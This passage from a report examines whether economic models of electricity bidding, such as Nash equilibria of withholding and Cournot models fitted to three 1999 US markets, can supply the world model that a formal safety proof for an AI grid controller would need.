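# Equilibrium and Agent-Based Models of Electricity Bidding as Part of a Verifiable Grid Model

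## Why a safety proof for a grid controller needs assumptions about bidders

Economists and engineers model electricity bidding to predict what power companies will offer to sell, and at what price, in markets that run every hour or half-hour. Regulators use these models to look for abuse of market power, and companies use them to plan. A newer use is in AI safety. Some researchers want to hand critical infrastructure to an AI system only after someone has proved mathematically that it will behave acceptably, and they named the electricity grid as one of the first places to try this. Such a proof must account for the companies that own the power stations, because they decide how much power the controller has to work with.

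### How an electricity market works

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires. What power stations put in has to match what customers take out from second to second, and any gap shows up in the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe. When demand D exceeds generation G, the difference comes out of the heavy machines spinning in the power stations. They slow down, and the frequency f falls at the rate

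df/dt = 50 × (G − D) / 2E

where E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. On a small system with 5,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, a shortfall of 50 megawatts (MW) takes the frequency down by a quarter of a hertz every second. Relays in Great Britain start to cut off customers at 48.8 hertz. The small system would get there in about five seconds if nothing responded.

In most countries, a single utility once owned the power stations and decided when they ran. In a liberalised system, separate companies own them and sell much of their output months ahead under fixed-price contracts, and much of the rest in an auction the day before delivery. Each generator submits an offer stating how much it will produce at each price. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first and continues until they cover demand. Under uniform-price settlement, every accepted generator receives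 the price of the most expensive accepted offer. Under pay-as-bid settlement, each receives the price it asked for, which gives it a reason to ask for more than its costs. Most markets also have a price cap, which limits what anyone may ask.

Forecasts go wrong and machines break, so a system operator corrects the result in the last hour or so before delivery. It does this through the balancing market, where it pays some generators to raise output and others to lower it. In Great Britain the National Energy System Operator (NESO) runs this market on pay-as-bid terms, and its control room sends instructions to gas and nuclear stations, wind farms and batteries. An AI grid controller would take over some of that work, or advise the people who do it.

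### A market with two large firms

Take a single hour in which customers want 1,050 MW whatever the price, under uniform-price settlement. These are the suppliers:

| Supplier | Capacity | Marginal cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Small owners of wind and nuclear plants | 400 MW | £10 |
| Firm A, two gas units of 200 MW | 400 MW | £40 |
| Firm B, two gas units of 200 MW | 400 MW | £50 |
| Small owners of old oil-fired plants | 300 MW | £120 |

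Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour (MWh). The small owners form a competitive fringe, meaning none of them can move the price, so each takes it as given and offers at marginal cost. If A and B do the same, the operator accepts 400 MW from the cheap fringe, 400 MW from A and 250 MW from B, and the price is £50 per MWh. Firm A makes £10 on each of its 400 MWh, or £4,000. Firm B only covers its running costs.

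Now suppose A leaves one of its units out of the auction. The plants with costs of £50 or less can supply only 1,000 MW, so the operator needs another 50 MW from the oil plants, and the price rises to £120. A sells half as much as before and makes 200 × £80 = £16,000. This is called withholding, which means offering less than a plant could profitably produce, or offering its output at a very high price, to raise the market price. A can do this because of its residual demand, which is total demand minus what all other suppliers offer at each price. At any price between £50 and £120, the others offer 800 MW, so only A can serve the remaining 250 MW.

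A earns even more here by withholding its second unit through a high price. If it offers the unit at £119, A sells 250 MWh at that price and makes £19,750. Customers pay about the same under either form of withholding, but the difference matters a lot to a grid controller. It can call on a unit priced at £119 when something breaks, while a cold unit that A never offered may take hours to start.

Contracts change the profit from withholding, because a higher spot price benefits A only on its net position, meaning its production minus what it has already sold at fixed prices. Suppose A has already sold 300 MWh at a fixed £60/MWh. Its net position is plus 100 MWh when both units run and minus 100 MWh when only one does. With both running, A makes £7,000. With one running, it has to buy the missing 100 MWh at the £120/MWh spot price caused by its own withholding, and it loses £2,000.

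Firm B can withhold too. With no contracts, and with each firm either offering a unit at cost or leaving it out, the hour can go four ways:

| Who leaves out a unit | Price | A's profit | B's profit | Spare capacity on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £50 | £4,000 | £0 | 450 MW |
| A only | £120 | £16,000 | £28,000 | 250 MW |
| B only | £120 | £32,000 | £14,000 | 250 MW |
| Both | £120 | £16,000 | £14,000 | 50 MW |

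A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing its own alone. "Neither" is not an equilibrium because either firm would gain by withholding, and "Both" is not one because either would gain by bringing its unit back. The two middle rows are equilibria. Each firm would rather the other did the withholding, and the definition doesn't determine which of them will. In a third equilibrium, the firms choose at random, with A withholding half the time and B three times in seven. If A holds the 300 MWh contract, the only equilibrium is for A to run everything and B to withhold. An outsider therefore needs to know A's contracts to tell which case applies, and firms rarely publish those.

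A price cap can make matters worse. With a £100 cap, the oil plants drop out because they would run at a loss. Withholding is still profitable for A (200 × £60 = £12,000, if the price rises to the cap in a shortage), and the system is now 50 MW short, the same shortfall as in the frequency example above. Real caps are usually, but not always, far above the cost of any plant. The case economists argue over most is the California crisis of 2000.

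### Guaranteed-safe AI and the case for starting with the grid

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers prove a quantitative statement about an AI system before letting it act. It has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves the system meets the specification in that world model and produces a certificate that others can check.

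Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, worked this up into a research programme for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. He set it against ordinary testing. Testers run a system on a finite list of questions, and a clean result gives little confidence about the questions they left off. What he wanted was a bound of the form

P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p, for every C in I

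where C is a state of affairs in which the system might find itself, I is the whole family of plausible ones, which may be infinite, and p is a small number. One of his sample specifications limits to less than one in 10,000 the probability that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. AI systems would do much of the work of drafting the model and searching for the proof, and a small, simple program would check the result. People would still have to audit the world model, because every later step takes it as true.

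Balancing electricity grids was the first early demonstration that Dalrymple suggested, and he explained why more fully the next year in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025). Operators keep spare plants running at part load in case something fails, and they run the grid cautiously because they do not know in detail how close it is to a blackout. This caution wastes renewable energy, and Dalrymple cites a figure of over £3 billion a year for the cost of balancing the British grid. A better controller could run the system closer to its limits, but no operator will accept one that is only "probably safe". His examples of requirements that could be stated mathematically were a minimum voltage and a fixed number of minutes of backup power. He acknowledged that the guarantee holds only where the real setting is "consistent with the mathematical model", and that operators would have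 to keep monitoring whether it is.

### What became of ARIA's grid projects

ARIA committed £59 million to the programme and divided it into tools for modelling and proof checking, machine learning, and applications. Its call for applications projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £5.4 million to about ten pilot teams, with a second phase of a little over £8 million planned for two to four teams. Real-time power dispatch was first on the call's list of candidate domains. The most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using a proven system in daily work by 2028.

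Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them was SAGEflex, led by the Oxford engineer Thomas Morstyn, which began in February 2025 and was due to end in May 2026. It focused on the many small devices at the edge of the grid, namely electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, which together could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. A central computer can't easily control millions of these devices, so the team used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many programs learn by trial and error to act together. In the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, Morstyn called the lack of rigorous safeguards the fundamental gap that keeps industry from adopting such methods.

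The team set out to build a graded series of test problems and a software platform that could later take in ARIA's proof tools. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists outputs including a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within network limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by capping their processors' power. This work is useful but addresses a different problem. SAGEflex's agents learn to cooperate, and the project description covers networks and uncertainty but does not mention companies that gain from scarcity. Longterm Wiki, a third-party database, lists a second energy project, SAINTES at the University of Exeter, on decision support for energy systems.

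The programme then changed direction. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and that ARIA had stopped the selection for the main machine-learning award. He now expected many of the capabilities that a dedicated team would have built to arrive without one. The tools would have uses beyond controlling physical systems, and his leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. He mentioned power grids as places whose internet connections need protecting.

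ARIA also cut back the applications strand in 2026. It reported in *Safeguarded AI* that it had moved its main focus to cybersecurity and dropped the planned second-phase call for physical applications. The existing pilots would run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few. Nora Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In the new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that £18 million meant for machine learning went to the tools instead. Ammann also gives a political reason for the change, which is that early international agreement to release powerful AI only through such proofs had become less likely. The plan still includes grid balancing as an example of what the tools might one day do, and Ammann leaves open whether to hold another applications call in 2027. According to the latest version of ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded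 AI*, the only call now open is for security-critical software.

The pilots' second phase, which might have developed a grid model into something an operator could use, will not happen under this programme as first planned. There is still demand for such a model. NESO is designing a new optimiser for its balancing mechanism with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab, and NESO's *The Volta programme* also includes a separate project on verification and validation.

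### Where the bidders enter the model

The physics is the easier part of building a provable grid controller. Once each station's output is set, the laws of electric circuits determine the flow on every line, and engineers can measure the quantities involved. In the frequency equation, however, G cannot exceed the capacity that firms have made available, and E depends on which machines are spinning, which also follows largely from the offers. Location matters too, because "A only" and "B only" give the same price in the example above but would load a weak line between the two firms quite differently.

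Dalrymple compared the equations behind a safety proof to those engineers use to show that a bridge can carry a certain weight. The comparison is fair for the voltage on a line but much weaker for backup power, because lorry drivers don't earn more when a bridge is near its limit, whereas power station owners do earn more when the grid is near its limit.

Suppose the specification for the two-firm market requires at least 200 MW of spare capacity at all times. If every firm is assumed to offer at cost, spare capacity is 450 MW and the specification can be proved. It can also be proved if the firms are assumed to settle into either of the Nash equilibria in the two middle rows, where spare capacity is 250 MW. In the third equilibrium, the firms choose at random, and both withhold in three hours out of every fourteen, which reduces spare capacity to 50 MW. The probability of breaking the specification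 is therefore either zero or about 21 per cent, depending on the assumption about bidders, even though the wires, plants and controller are identical in all three cases.

Contracts and market rules narrow what firms can do, and a proof could use those limits, but they still leave firms with choices. Operators buy reserve under contract ahead of time, some markets oblige plants to make offers, and in an emergency an operator may have powers to order a station to run. But firms still decide whether to offer that reserve, in an auction with its own large sellers, and a plant that reports a fault on an evening when supply is tight may or may not have one.

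ARIA asked for domains that are "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how the system works and the obstacle is how many interacting parts it has. Power flow easily meets that standard, but it is far less clear that bidding does. Economists have many models of how firms choose their offers, and they have tested a fair number of them on real markets. A proof would need a good deal more from a model than economists normally ask, so it is unclear whether any of these models can support one.

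## What a proof requires of a model of bidders

Economists usually model electricity bidding to find out whether prices are higher than costs justify, and a model that predicts the average price to within a few per cent is often accurate enough for that. A safety proof uses the same model to rule out rare events or to bound how often they happen.

### Levels of world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what a world model has to do. The model must cover every future effect of the AI system and its surroundings that bears on the safety specification, and where feasible it should err towards including too much. The paper ranks ways of building such a model by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column below applies this scale to electricity bidders, which the paper does not do.

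| Level | World model | Nearest equivalent for bidders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A controller trained on old dispatch records |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that imitates past bids |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | A program that proposes theories of bidding and weighs them against the published ones |
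| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full | The two-firm market above, with real plants, costs and contracts |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | None, since nobody can derive a company's strategy from physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Enough backup to survive anything any firm does |

Skalse and colleagues allow one system to combine strong models of the engineering with weaker models of the social side. A grid proof would need both, and its guarantee could be no better than the weaker models.

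They also doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, because such a model would amount to a general artificial intelligence. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check every one. Their formal definition allows this because the world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state of the world and each action, though the set may contain only one.

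Allowing a set lets the model represent uncertainty that comes without probabilities. A modeller can use maintenance records to estimate how often a gas turbine breaks down, but has no comparable evidence for whether A or B will withhold next winter. Economists call uncertainty of the latter kind Knightian. If a model assigns it an invented probability, the resulting guarantee will be precise but unfounded.

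### How an error in the model reaches the guarantee

Suppose a verifier has proved that the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p, using a model of bidders that is slightly wrong. Write P for the probabilities in the model and Q for the true ones. The usual measure of the gap between them is the total variation distance,

d = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

which is also the definition in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), a paper on learning systems with a safety check built in. Now run the same controller on the same wires, once with the modelled bidders and once with the real ones. The unsafe outcome U is one of the events that the definition covers, so its two probabilities differ by at most d:

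Q(U) ≤ P(U) + d ≤ p + d

With p at one in a million and d at 0.05, the bound is 0.050001, or about 5 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the error in the model of bidders, so most of the proof's precision is lost.

The real risk can be as high as that bound. Suppose the two-firm market requires 200 MW of spare capacity, and the model has A withholding one unit and B running everything in every hour. Spare capacity in the model is then always 250 MW, and the proved probability of a breach is zero. If B in reality also withholds in one hour out of twenty, d is 0.05 and the requirement is breached in each of those hours. Most economists would be pleased with a model that is right about both firms 95 per cent of the time. But to hold the total risk to two in a million, the model could be wrong in only one hour in a million, or about one hour in 114 years.

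Some modeling errors do not invalidate a proof. If a model always puts spare capacity 1 MW too low, it never matches reality, so d is 1, the largest value possible, but a proof of at least 200 MW of spare capacity in that model still holds in the real market. The proof requires a model that does not understate the chance of dangerous hours. Underestimating spare capacity is safe, but the safe direction of error may be less obvious for the load on a particular line, since a firm that offers more than the model expects can overload it.

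Errors also build up over time. Skalse and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a proved policy should meet its specification over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the same expression for the overlap between a true process and a modelled one that differ by a fixed distance at each step. The older method added up the errors, which for 5 per cent an hour over a day comes to 120 per cent and so gives no bound. The sharper formula gives 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29, which is too low to be a useful guarantee.

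Lobel and Parr also show that no better general formula exists. Their example has a good state and a bad state. In one version the system always stays in the good state, and in the other it moves to the bad state with a small fixed probability at each step and never returns. For very small errors the two methods nearly agree. The practical rule, given in *RECREG* (2026), a paper on blocking a learning system's unsafe actions, is that the error at each step must be no larger than the total tolerated error divided by the number of steps. For a day of hourly steps and a total tolerance of one in a million, the error can be at most one in 24 million per hour.

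### How much a clean record can certify

Perhaps the modeller can show from data that the error is small. Let q be the probability of a bad hour, meaning one in which the bidders do something that the model excludes. If hours are independent, the chance of seeing no bad hour in n hours is (1 − q)ⁿ. When none has been seen, setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for q gives the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. For large n the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might take that as proof that it was rare.

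A year has 8,760 hours, so a full year without a bad hour gives an upper bound of about 0.00034 on the probability of a bad hour, which still allows three bad hours a year. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million hours without a bad one, or about 342 years.

The same arithmetic applies to an example in Skalse and colleagues, who write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That bound holds with about 63 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about three failures per million miles. Skalse and colleagues add that the inference holds only while conditions stay the same, and that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

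Real hours are not independent, so the bound is much weaker in practice. A cold spell lasts for days, a broken turbine is out for weeks, and a contract that changes a firm's net position can run for a season. If, as a rough extreme, all the hours in a week are alike, each week counts as one observation. A clean year then gives 52 observations and an upper bound of nearly 6 per cent, and lowering that bound to one in a million would take more than 57,000 clean years.

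The market doesn't stay the same for that long either. Firms merge, close plants, build batteries and sign new contracts, and regulators change the rules. England and Wales opened their wholesale market in 1990. If every hour since then had been clean and independent, the record would support a bound of about one in 100,000 per hour. But the government replaced the trading system in 2001, about a third of the way through that record. An outsider would also struggle to tell which hours were clean, since a withheld plant and a broken one look the same in the auction results.

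So no market will ever supply enough data to certify a model of bidders to one in a million by counting observations. If that level of confidence is possible at all, it has to come from a reason why firms cannot or will not do certain things, which we can then check against the data.

### Four requirements

A model that provided such a reason would have to predict both prices and quantities correctly, in rare hours as well as typical ones. It would have to remain correct after the controller changes how the grid is run. If the market has several equilibria, the model would have to cover all of them.

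Economists usually test their models against prices, because prices are public. In the two-firm market, withholding raises the price to £119 or £120 whether it leaves 450 MW, 250 MW or 50 MW of spare capacity. A model could therefore match the price to within a pound in every hour of the year and still be no use for proving anything about reserves. For a proof about lines or voltages, the model must also correctly predict which plants are running.

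Averages can also hide the dangerous hours. When the two firms choose at random, as they do in the third equilibrium, spare capacity averages 264 MW, compared with a steady 250 MW when only one firm withholds, but only the random case ever breaks the 200 MW requirement. Withholding is most profitable when spare capacity is lowest, so a model's errors are unlikely to be confined to quiet hours, when they would do little harm. Kahn, Cramton and colleagues (2001), in *Pricing in the California Power Exchange Electricity Market*, a report by four economists to the company that ran California's day-ahead auction, pointed out that at peak demand a modest amount of withholding is enough to raise the price, even in an industry without a few dominant firms.

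The hardest of these requirements to test is that a model stay accurate after the rules change. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may break down under another because people adjust to the new policy, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. Kahn and colleagues faced a clear case of it when California was considering a switch from uniform-price to pay-as-bid settlement, which supporters expected to bring large savings. In the panel's example, five equal blocks of power cost $30, $40, $50, $60 and $70 per MWh to produce. Under uniform pricing, every block earns $70. If the firms kept offering at cost, pay-as-bid would lower the average price to $50. The panel called it the "one absolute certainty" that they would not. Each firm would offer at what it expected the highest accepted price to be, $70, and the saving would disappear.

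The panel also expected that firms would guess the clearing price differently, so a cheap plant whose owner guessed too high would lose to a more expensive one whose owner had bid cautiously. A model fitted to the old bids would have missed both effects. These predictions came from auction theory, though the panel also cited an experiment in which the US Treasury tried both settlement methods in its own auctions and found no clear difference in average prices.

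A new grid controller can change how bidders respond even if the market rules stay the same. It may keep less reserve, call on plants in a different order or respond faster to a shortage, and each of these changes what a given offer earns. Every bid on record was a response to the old control room, but the proof has to cover bids made in response to a controller that nobody has yet switched on. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes the same general problem in AI systems that learn from data. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions without being able to work out what happens when visibility is deliberately changed. This is a reason to prefer models built from costs and incentives, which can at least predict bids when the rules change, though the predictions may be wrong.

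A program that searches for a Nash equilibrium commonly stops at the first one it finds. Suppose B's two units sit behind a line that can carry 300 MW. If B withholds, it produces 200 MW, which is within the line's limit. If A withholds, B produces 400 MW and overloads the line by a third. Both outcomes are equilibria with a price of £120. A verifier that checks only the case where B withholds will certify a controller that fails in the other. Past behaviour is a weak guide to which case applies, because one new contract can change which firm prefers to withhold. The verifier therefore has to check every equilibrium and report the worst result, but in a market with dozens of firms, even listing the equilibria may be infeasible. Firms that are still learning how a new market works may not be at any equilibrium.

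### Margins and monitoring

Engineers will reply that every model is wrong, yet they still certify bridges, aircraft and nuclear plants. Skalse and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the figure below 0.4 per cent. In response to the objection that the world is too complex to model, they argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty and that other approaches to safety also rely on assumptions, but leave them unstated. Both points are good reasons to state assumptions openly, but they don't justify a figure of one in a million. Skalse and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models of the world are possible. That argument fits a superhuman planner better than a dispatch controller, which can cause a blackout without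 being able to predict anyone's bids.

Engineers deal with imperfect models in two main ways, by adding a margin and by monitoring for problems. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) gives an example of a margin for a sensor system that sometimes fails to detect what is in front of it. The method divides the situations the system may meet into bins and gives each bin a range for the detection rate, at a stated level of confidence. The verifier then has to allow for every rate in the range. If the ranges all contain the true rates, the model errs on the safe side. An engineer can test a sensor as often as the method requires, but can't do the same with a power company, which can also profit from bidding in ways the model doesn't predict.

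A margin can still work on a grid. If the operator owned a 200 MW battery and kept it out of the auction, spare capacity in the two-firm market would be at least 250 MW in all four rows of the earlier table for as long as the battery lasted, and nobody would need to know which row applied. But the margin costs money. Dalrymple argued for an AI controller because operators now run the grid too cautiously, and a margin wide enough to cover the worst that bidders might do gives up some of the saving from running it less cautiously.

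Monitoring means checking during operation that the assumptions still hold. Skalse and colleagues want the system to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and to switch to a trustworthy backup if it finds any, since the controller of a moving car can't just be turned off. They also suggest issuing the guarantee for a limited period and renewing it, which reduces the build-up of error. Ammann includes the same arrangement in ARIA's new plan, with the main controller, the monitor and the backup certified as one system.

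Bids suit this approach quite well because a monitor can read them before delivery. In Great Britain firms must finalise their offers an hour ahead, so a controller planning the next hour doesn't need to predict them. It does need to predict them when deciding whether to start a plant that takes six hours to warm up. Monitoring also may not reduce the risk enough. If d is 0.05 and the monitor catches 99 per cent of the bad hours in time, the remaining 0.0005 is still 500 times the target of one in a million, before counting any failures of the backup. If both firms have left a unit cold, the backup controller has the same 50 MW as the controller it replaced, unless the operator bought more reserve in advance.

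## Cournot models and their fit to three American markets in 1999

In a Cournot model, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price is whatever buyers will pay for the total. Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician, published the idea in 1838. Real generators attach a price to every block of output they offer, so the model leaves out much of how they bid. But it needs very little calculation to produce a price from a list of plants, costs and contracts. It also explains why firms withhold output by deriving this from their profits, which a record of past bids cannot do.

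### The Cournot condition

Modellers single out the firms that are large enough to move the price and treat everyone else as a competitive fringe. Customers hardly react to the wholesale price from hour to hour, so the residual demand facing the large firms slopes only because importers and small plants supply more when the price rises. Write P(Q) for the price at which the large firms can together sell Q megawatts. Suppose one of them produces q and has already sold f at a fixed price. Its profit for the hour is

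profit = P(Q) × (q − f) + revenue from fixed-price sales − cost of producing q

If it produces one more megawatt-hour, it receives the price P but also pushes the price down a little on its whole net position, q − f. It gains from producing more until

P + (q − f) × P′(Q) = marginal cost

where P′(Q), a negative number, is the change in price when total output rises by one megawatt. Each firm takes the quantities of the others as given, and when the condition holds for all of them at once the result is a Nash equilibrium. A firm that has sold exactly what it produces has a net position of zero, so it runs its plants until price equals cost, as a small firm would. A firm that has sold more than it produces wants a low price and will run some plants at a loss to get one.

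Suppose five equal firms have a marginal cost of $30 per MWh and face a residual demand of Q = 20,000 − 100P. One more megawatt lowers the price by a cent, so a firm with no fixed-price sales maximizes profit when P − q/100 = 30, which means it produces 100 × (P − 30). The five firms' total output equals demand at a price of $58.33. The table also shows the results if imports respond half as strongly, or if each firm has sold 2,000 MW at a fixed price.

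| Case | Price per MWh | Output of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Firms offer at cost | $30 | 3,400 MW |
| Cournot | $58 | 2,833 MW |
| Cournot, residual demand 20,000 − 50P | $92 | 3,083 MW |
| Cournot, 2,000 MW sold at a fixed price | $42 | 3,167 MW |

In general, with n firms, marginal cost c, total fixed-price sales F and residual demand a − bP, the price is

P = (a + nbc − F) / (b(n + 1))

A 200 MW error in the demand level, a, changes the price in the example by 33 cents. The import response, b, has a much larger effect.

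In the basic Cournot case, the five firms together produce 2,833 MW less than they would if they offered at cost, and imports and small plants make up the difference. The model does not establish whether the idle capacity was never offered or was offered at too high a price to be used. Bose, Cai and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Role of a Market Maker in Networked Cournot Competition* that a Cournot firm in effect offers one fixed quantity at any price. Taken literally, this means the firm does not offer the rest of its capacity at all, though a real firm might have offered it at $150.

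### Why firms sell in advance

Firms choose the level of f, and *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency* (Allaz and Vila, 1993) shows that they have a strategic reason to raise it. When one of two Cournot firms sells forward, meaning at a price fixed before delivery, it will want to produce more, and its rival, knowing this, produces less. Each firm therefore sells forward, total output rises, and both earn less than they would without a forward market. As the number of trading rounds before delivery grows, the outcome approaches the competitive one.

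Bushnell's *Oligopoly Equilibria in Electricity Contract Markets* (2005) extended the result to any number of firms and to rising costs. In the five-firm example, a firm that sells an extra 100 MW forward raises its output by 83 MW, and each of its four rivals cuts its output by 17 MW. With constant costs, one round of contracting has the same effect on the markup as squaring the number of firms. The five firms would sell 80 per cent of their output forward, and the price would be about $37, the same as with 25 firms and no forward contracts.

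The mechanism works only if rivals can see the contract. A confidential contract changes its owner's output but gives rivals no reason to cut theirs, so on Bushnell's account a risk-neutral producer would rather not sign one. *Secret Bilateral Forward Contracting* likewise concludes that a secret contract changes the output of the firms that sign it but not that of other firms. Bushnell also cites work in which firms that sell differentiated products and compete on price use forward markets to soften competition.

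### Three markets in the summer of 1999

Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia (2007) applied the Cournot condition to real data in *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition*, which the American Economic Review published the following year. They simulated every hour from June to September 1999 in California, New England and PJM (Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland), the first three American markets to restructure.

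For each large fossil-fuelled plant, they calculated marginal cost from its fuel efficiency, fuel prices, pollution permits and maintenance. They treated firms with less than 800 MW as the fringe and took the output of nuclear and hydroelectric plants as given. To measure how imports respond to price, they used a statistical method that isolates price changes caused by demand. They estimated that a 10 per cent rise in price increased imports by about 510 MW in California, 130 MW in New England and 80 MW in PJM.

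The three markets also differed in their fixed-price sales. Regulators had frozen retail tariffs, so a commitment to supply households had the same effect as a fixed-price contract. In PJM the utilities kept both their power stations and their customers. Many New England utilities sold their stations but signed long-term supply contracts, often with the stations' new owners. California's utilities bought mostly on the spot market, and the companies that had bought their gas plants had almost no fixed-price commitments. Bushnell's 2005 paper puts the share of output covered by such commitments at 85 per cent in PJM, 50 per cent in New England and zero in California.

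These are the average prices per MWh in peak hours, from 11 am to 8 pm on weekdays:

| Market | Actual | Cournot with commitments | Competitive | Cournot without commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $43 | $45 | $35 | $45 |
| New England | $55 | $55 | $42 | $280 |
| PJM | $97 | $87 | $35 | $1,000 |

Bushnell and colleagues concluded that market structure predicts prices well only when the model includes the commitments. Without them, as the last column shows, simulated PJM prices reach the $1,000 cap whenever demand exceeds about half of installed capacity, and they stay at the cap throughout peak hours.

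The reason lies in how they modelled imports. They assumed that imports rise with the logarithm of the price, at a rate β, and with that assumption the Cournot condition becomes

(P − marginal cost) / P = (q − f) / β

For PJM, β is 861 MW. A firm with a net position of 430 MW therefore wants a price of twice its cost, and a firm with a net position above 861 MW would always gain from a higher price. PJM had nine large firms, so without commitments they could satisfy the condition only by producing less than 7,800 MW in total, in a market with a peak demand of nearly 52,000 MW. The simulated price hits the cap long before demand reaches that peak.

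The commitments also affected which plants ran. Bushnell and colleagues estimate that production costs in the two eastern markets would have risen by more than 45 per cent if regulators had blocked the commitments, mostly because expensive imports would have replaced cheaper local plants. A modeller who gets the contracts wrong will therefore get the power flows wrong as well as the prices.

### How good the fit is

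The simulations use information that nobody has in advance, including the price they are meant to explain. Bushnell and colleagues set the position of each hour's residual demand curve by adding the large firms' actual output in that hour to β times the logarithm of the actual price. If the simulated firms produce the same total as the real ones, the formula therefore returns the real price exactly, regardless of the theory used to simulate them.

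The effect is largest when supplies are short. Suppose the PJM price jumps from $33 to $999 and imports do not change. Under the formula, this counts as a shock that removed about 2,900 MW of imports, so demand on the simulated firms rises by that amount. In California, the highest simulated price is $233.80 under both the Cournot and the competitive model, and the highest real price was $225. The simulated firms had probably run out of capacity in that hour under both models, so the demand curve alone set the price. The exercise was a fit to the summer of 1999, not a forecast, and it was useful for deciding whether contracts matter.

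The main measure of fit is also generous. Bushnell and colleagues report an R² of 0.94 for the Cournot model in California, 0.82 in New England and 0.78 in PJM. The usual R² compares a model's total squared error with the total squared deviation of prices from their average, but theirs compares it with the total of the squared prices. Guessing California's average price of $29.69 in every hour would therefore score about 0.71. The competitive model scores 0.92 there, so the California data barely distinguish the two models. The difference is clear in New England, where the competitive model scores 0.69, and clearest in PJM, where it scores 0.18.

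Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the Cournot model's typical hourly error (the root mean square) was about $9 in California, $29 in New England and $61 in PJM, where the average price was $46.

The median peak price was closer to the competitive simulation than to the Cournot one in all three markets. In PJM the actual median was $33.17, against $33.27 for the competitive model and $36.00 for Cournot. The Cournot model's advantage for a safety proof is that it produces price spikes in a few expensive hours, whereas the competitive model never gives a PJM price above $76. The score of 0.78 in PJM means that the simulated spikes mostly fell in the right hours, although the demand formula helped to put them there.

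The off-peak fit is poor. Both simulations overestimated average off-peak prices in every market. In California, the actual average was about $24, against $26 in the competitive model and $30 in the Cournot model. One cause is that the cost data exclude start-up costs. An owner may run a plant at a loss overnight to avoid shutting down and restarting in the morning.

Part of the explanation in New England may be strategic. The largest producer there, Northeast Utilities, had promised its retail customers more power at peak than its own plants could produce, so it gained from low prices. In off-peak hours in September, the median Cournot price was $27, below the competitive median of $31, and the actual median was about $26. A proof about line loads would have to allow for this kind of overproduction too.

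Bushnell and colleagues present the two simulations as bounds on what firms can achieve without colluding or reacting to each other over time. With the commitments included, only one of the six average prices, California's peak price, fell between those bounds. Peak prices were above the upper bound in PJM and slightly above it in New England, and all three off-peak averages were below the lower bound. Bushnell and colleagues give sensible explanations for the misses, including errors in the cost data and the difference between average and actual outages, but a verifier that relied on the bounds would still have been wrong about five of the six averages.

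Bushnell and colleagues also compared the simulations with the output of individual firms. Actual output was far less extreme than in the simulated case without commitments, and they concluded that firms outside California followed strategies more complex than Cournot. A study by Mansur, which they cite, gives some independent support for the role of net positions. When PJM moved from regulated to free bidding between 1998 and 1999, the two main net sellers cut their output relative to the firms that were net buyers. This is evidence of the direction of the change, but a proof about reserves would also need its size.

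### What the analyst must know in advance

Someone who used this model to plan tomorrow's operation would need the same inputs before the event.

| Input | How the 1999 study obtained it | What a grid operator has a day ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Level of residual demand | Worked back from the actual price and output | A forecast |
| Import response | Estimated from four months of prices and flows | An estimate from earlier months |
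| Fixed-price sales | Public retail commitments, partly estimated | The public part |
| Outages | Each plant's average availability | Notices from the owners |

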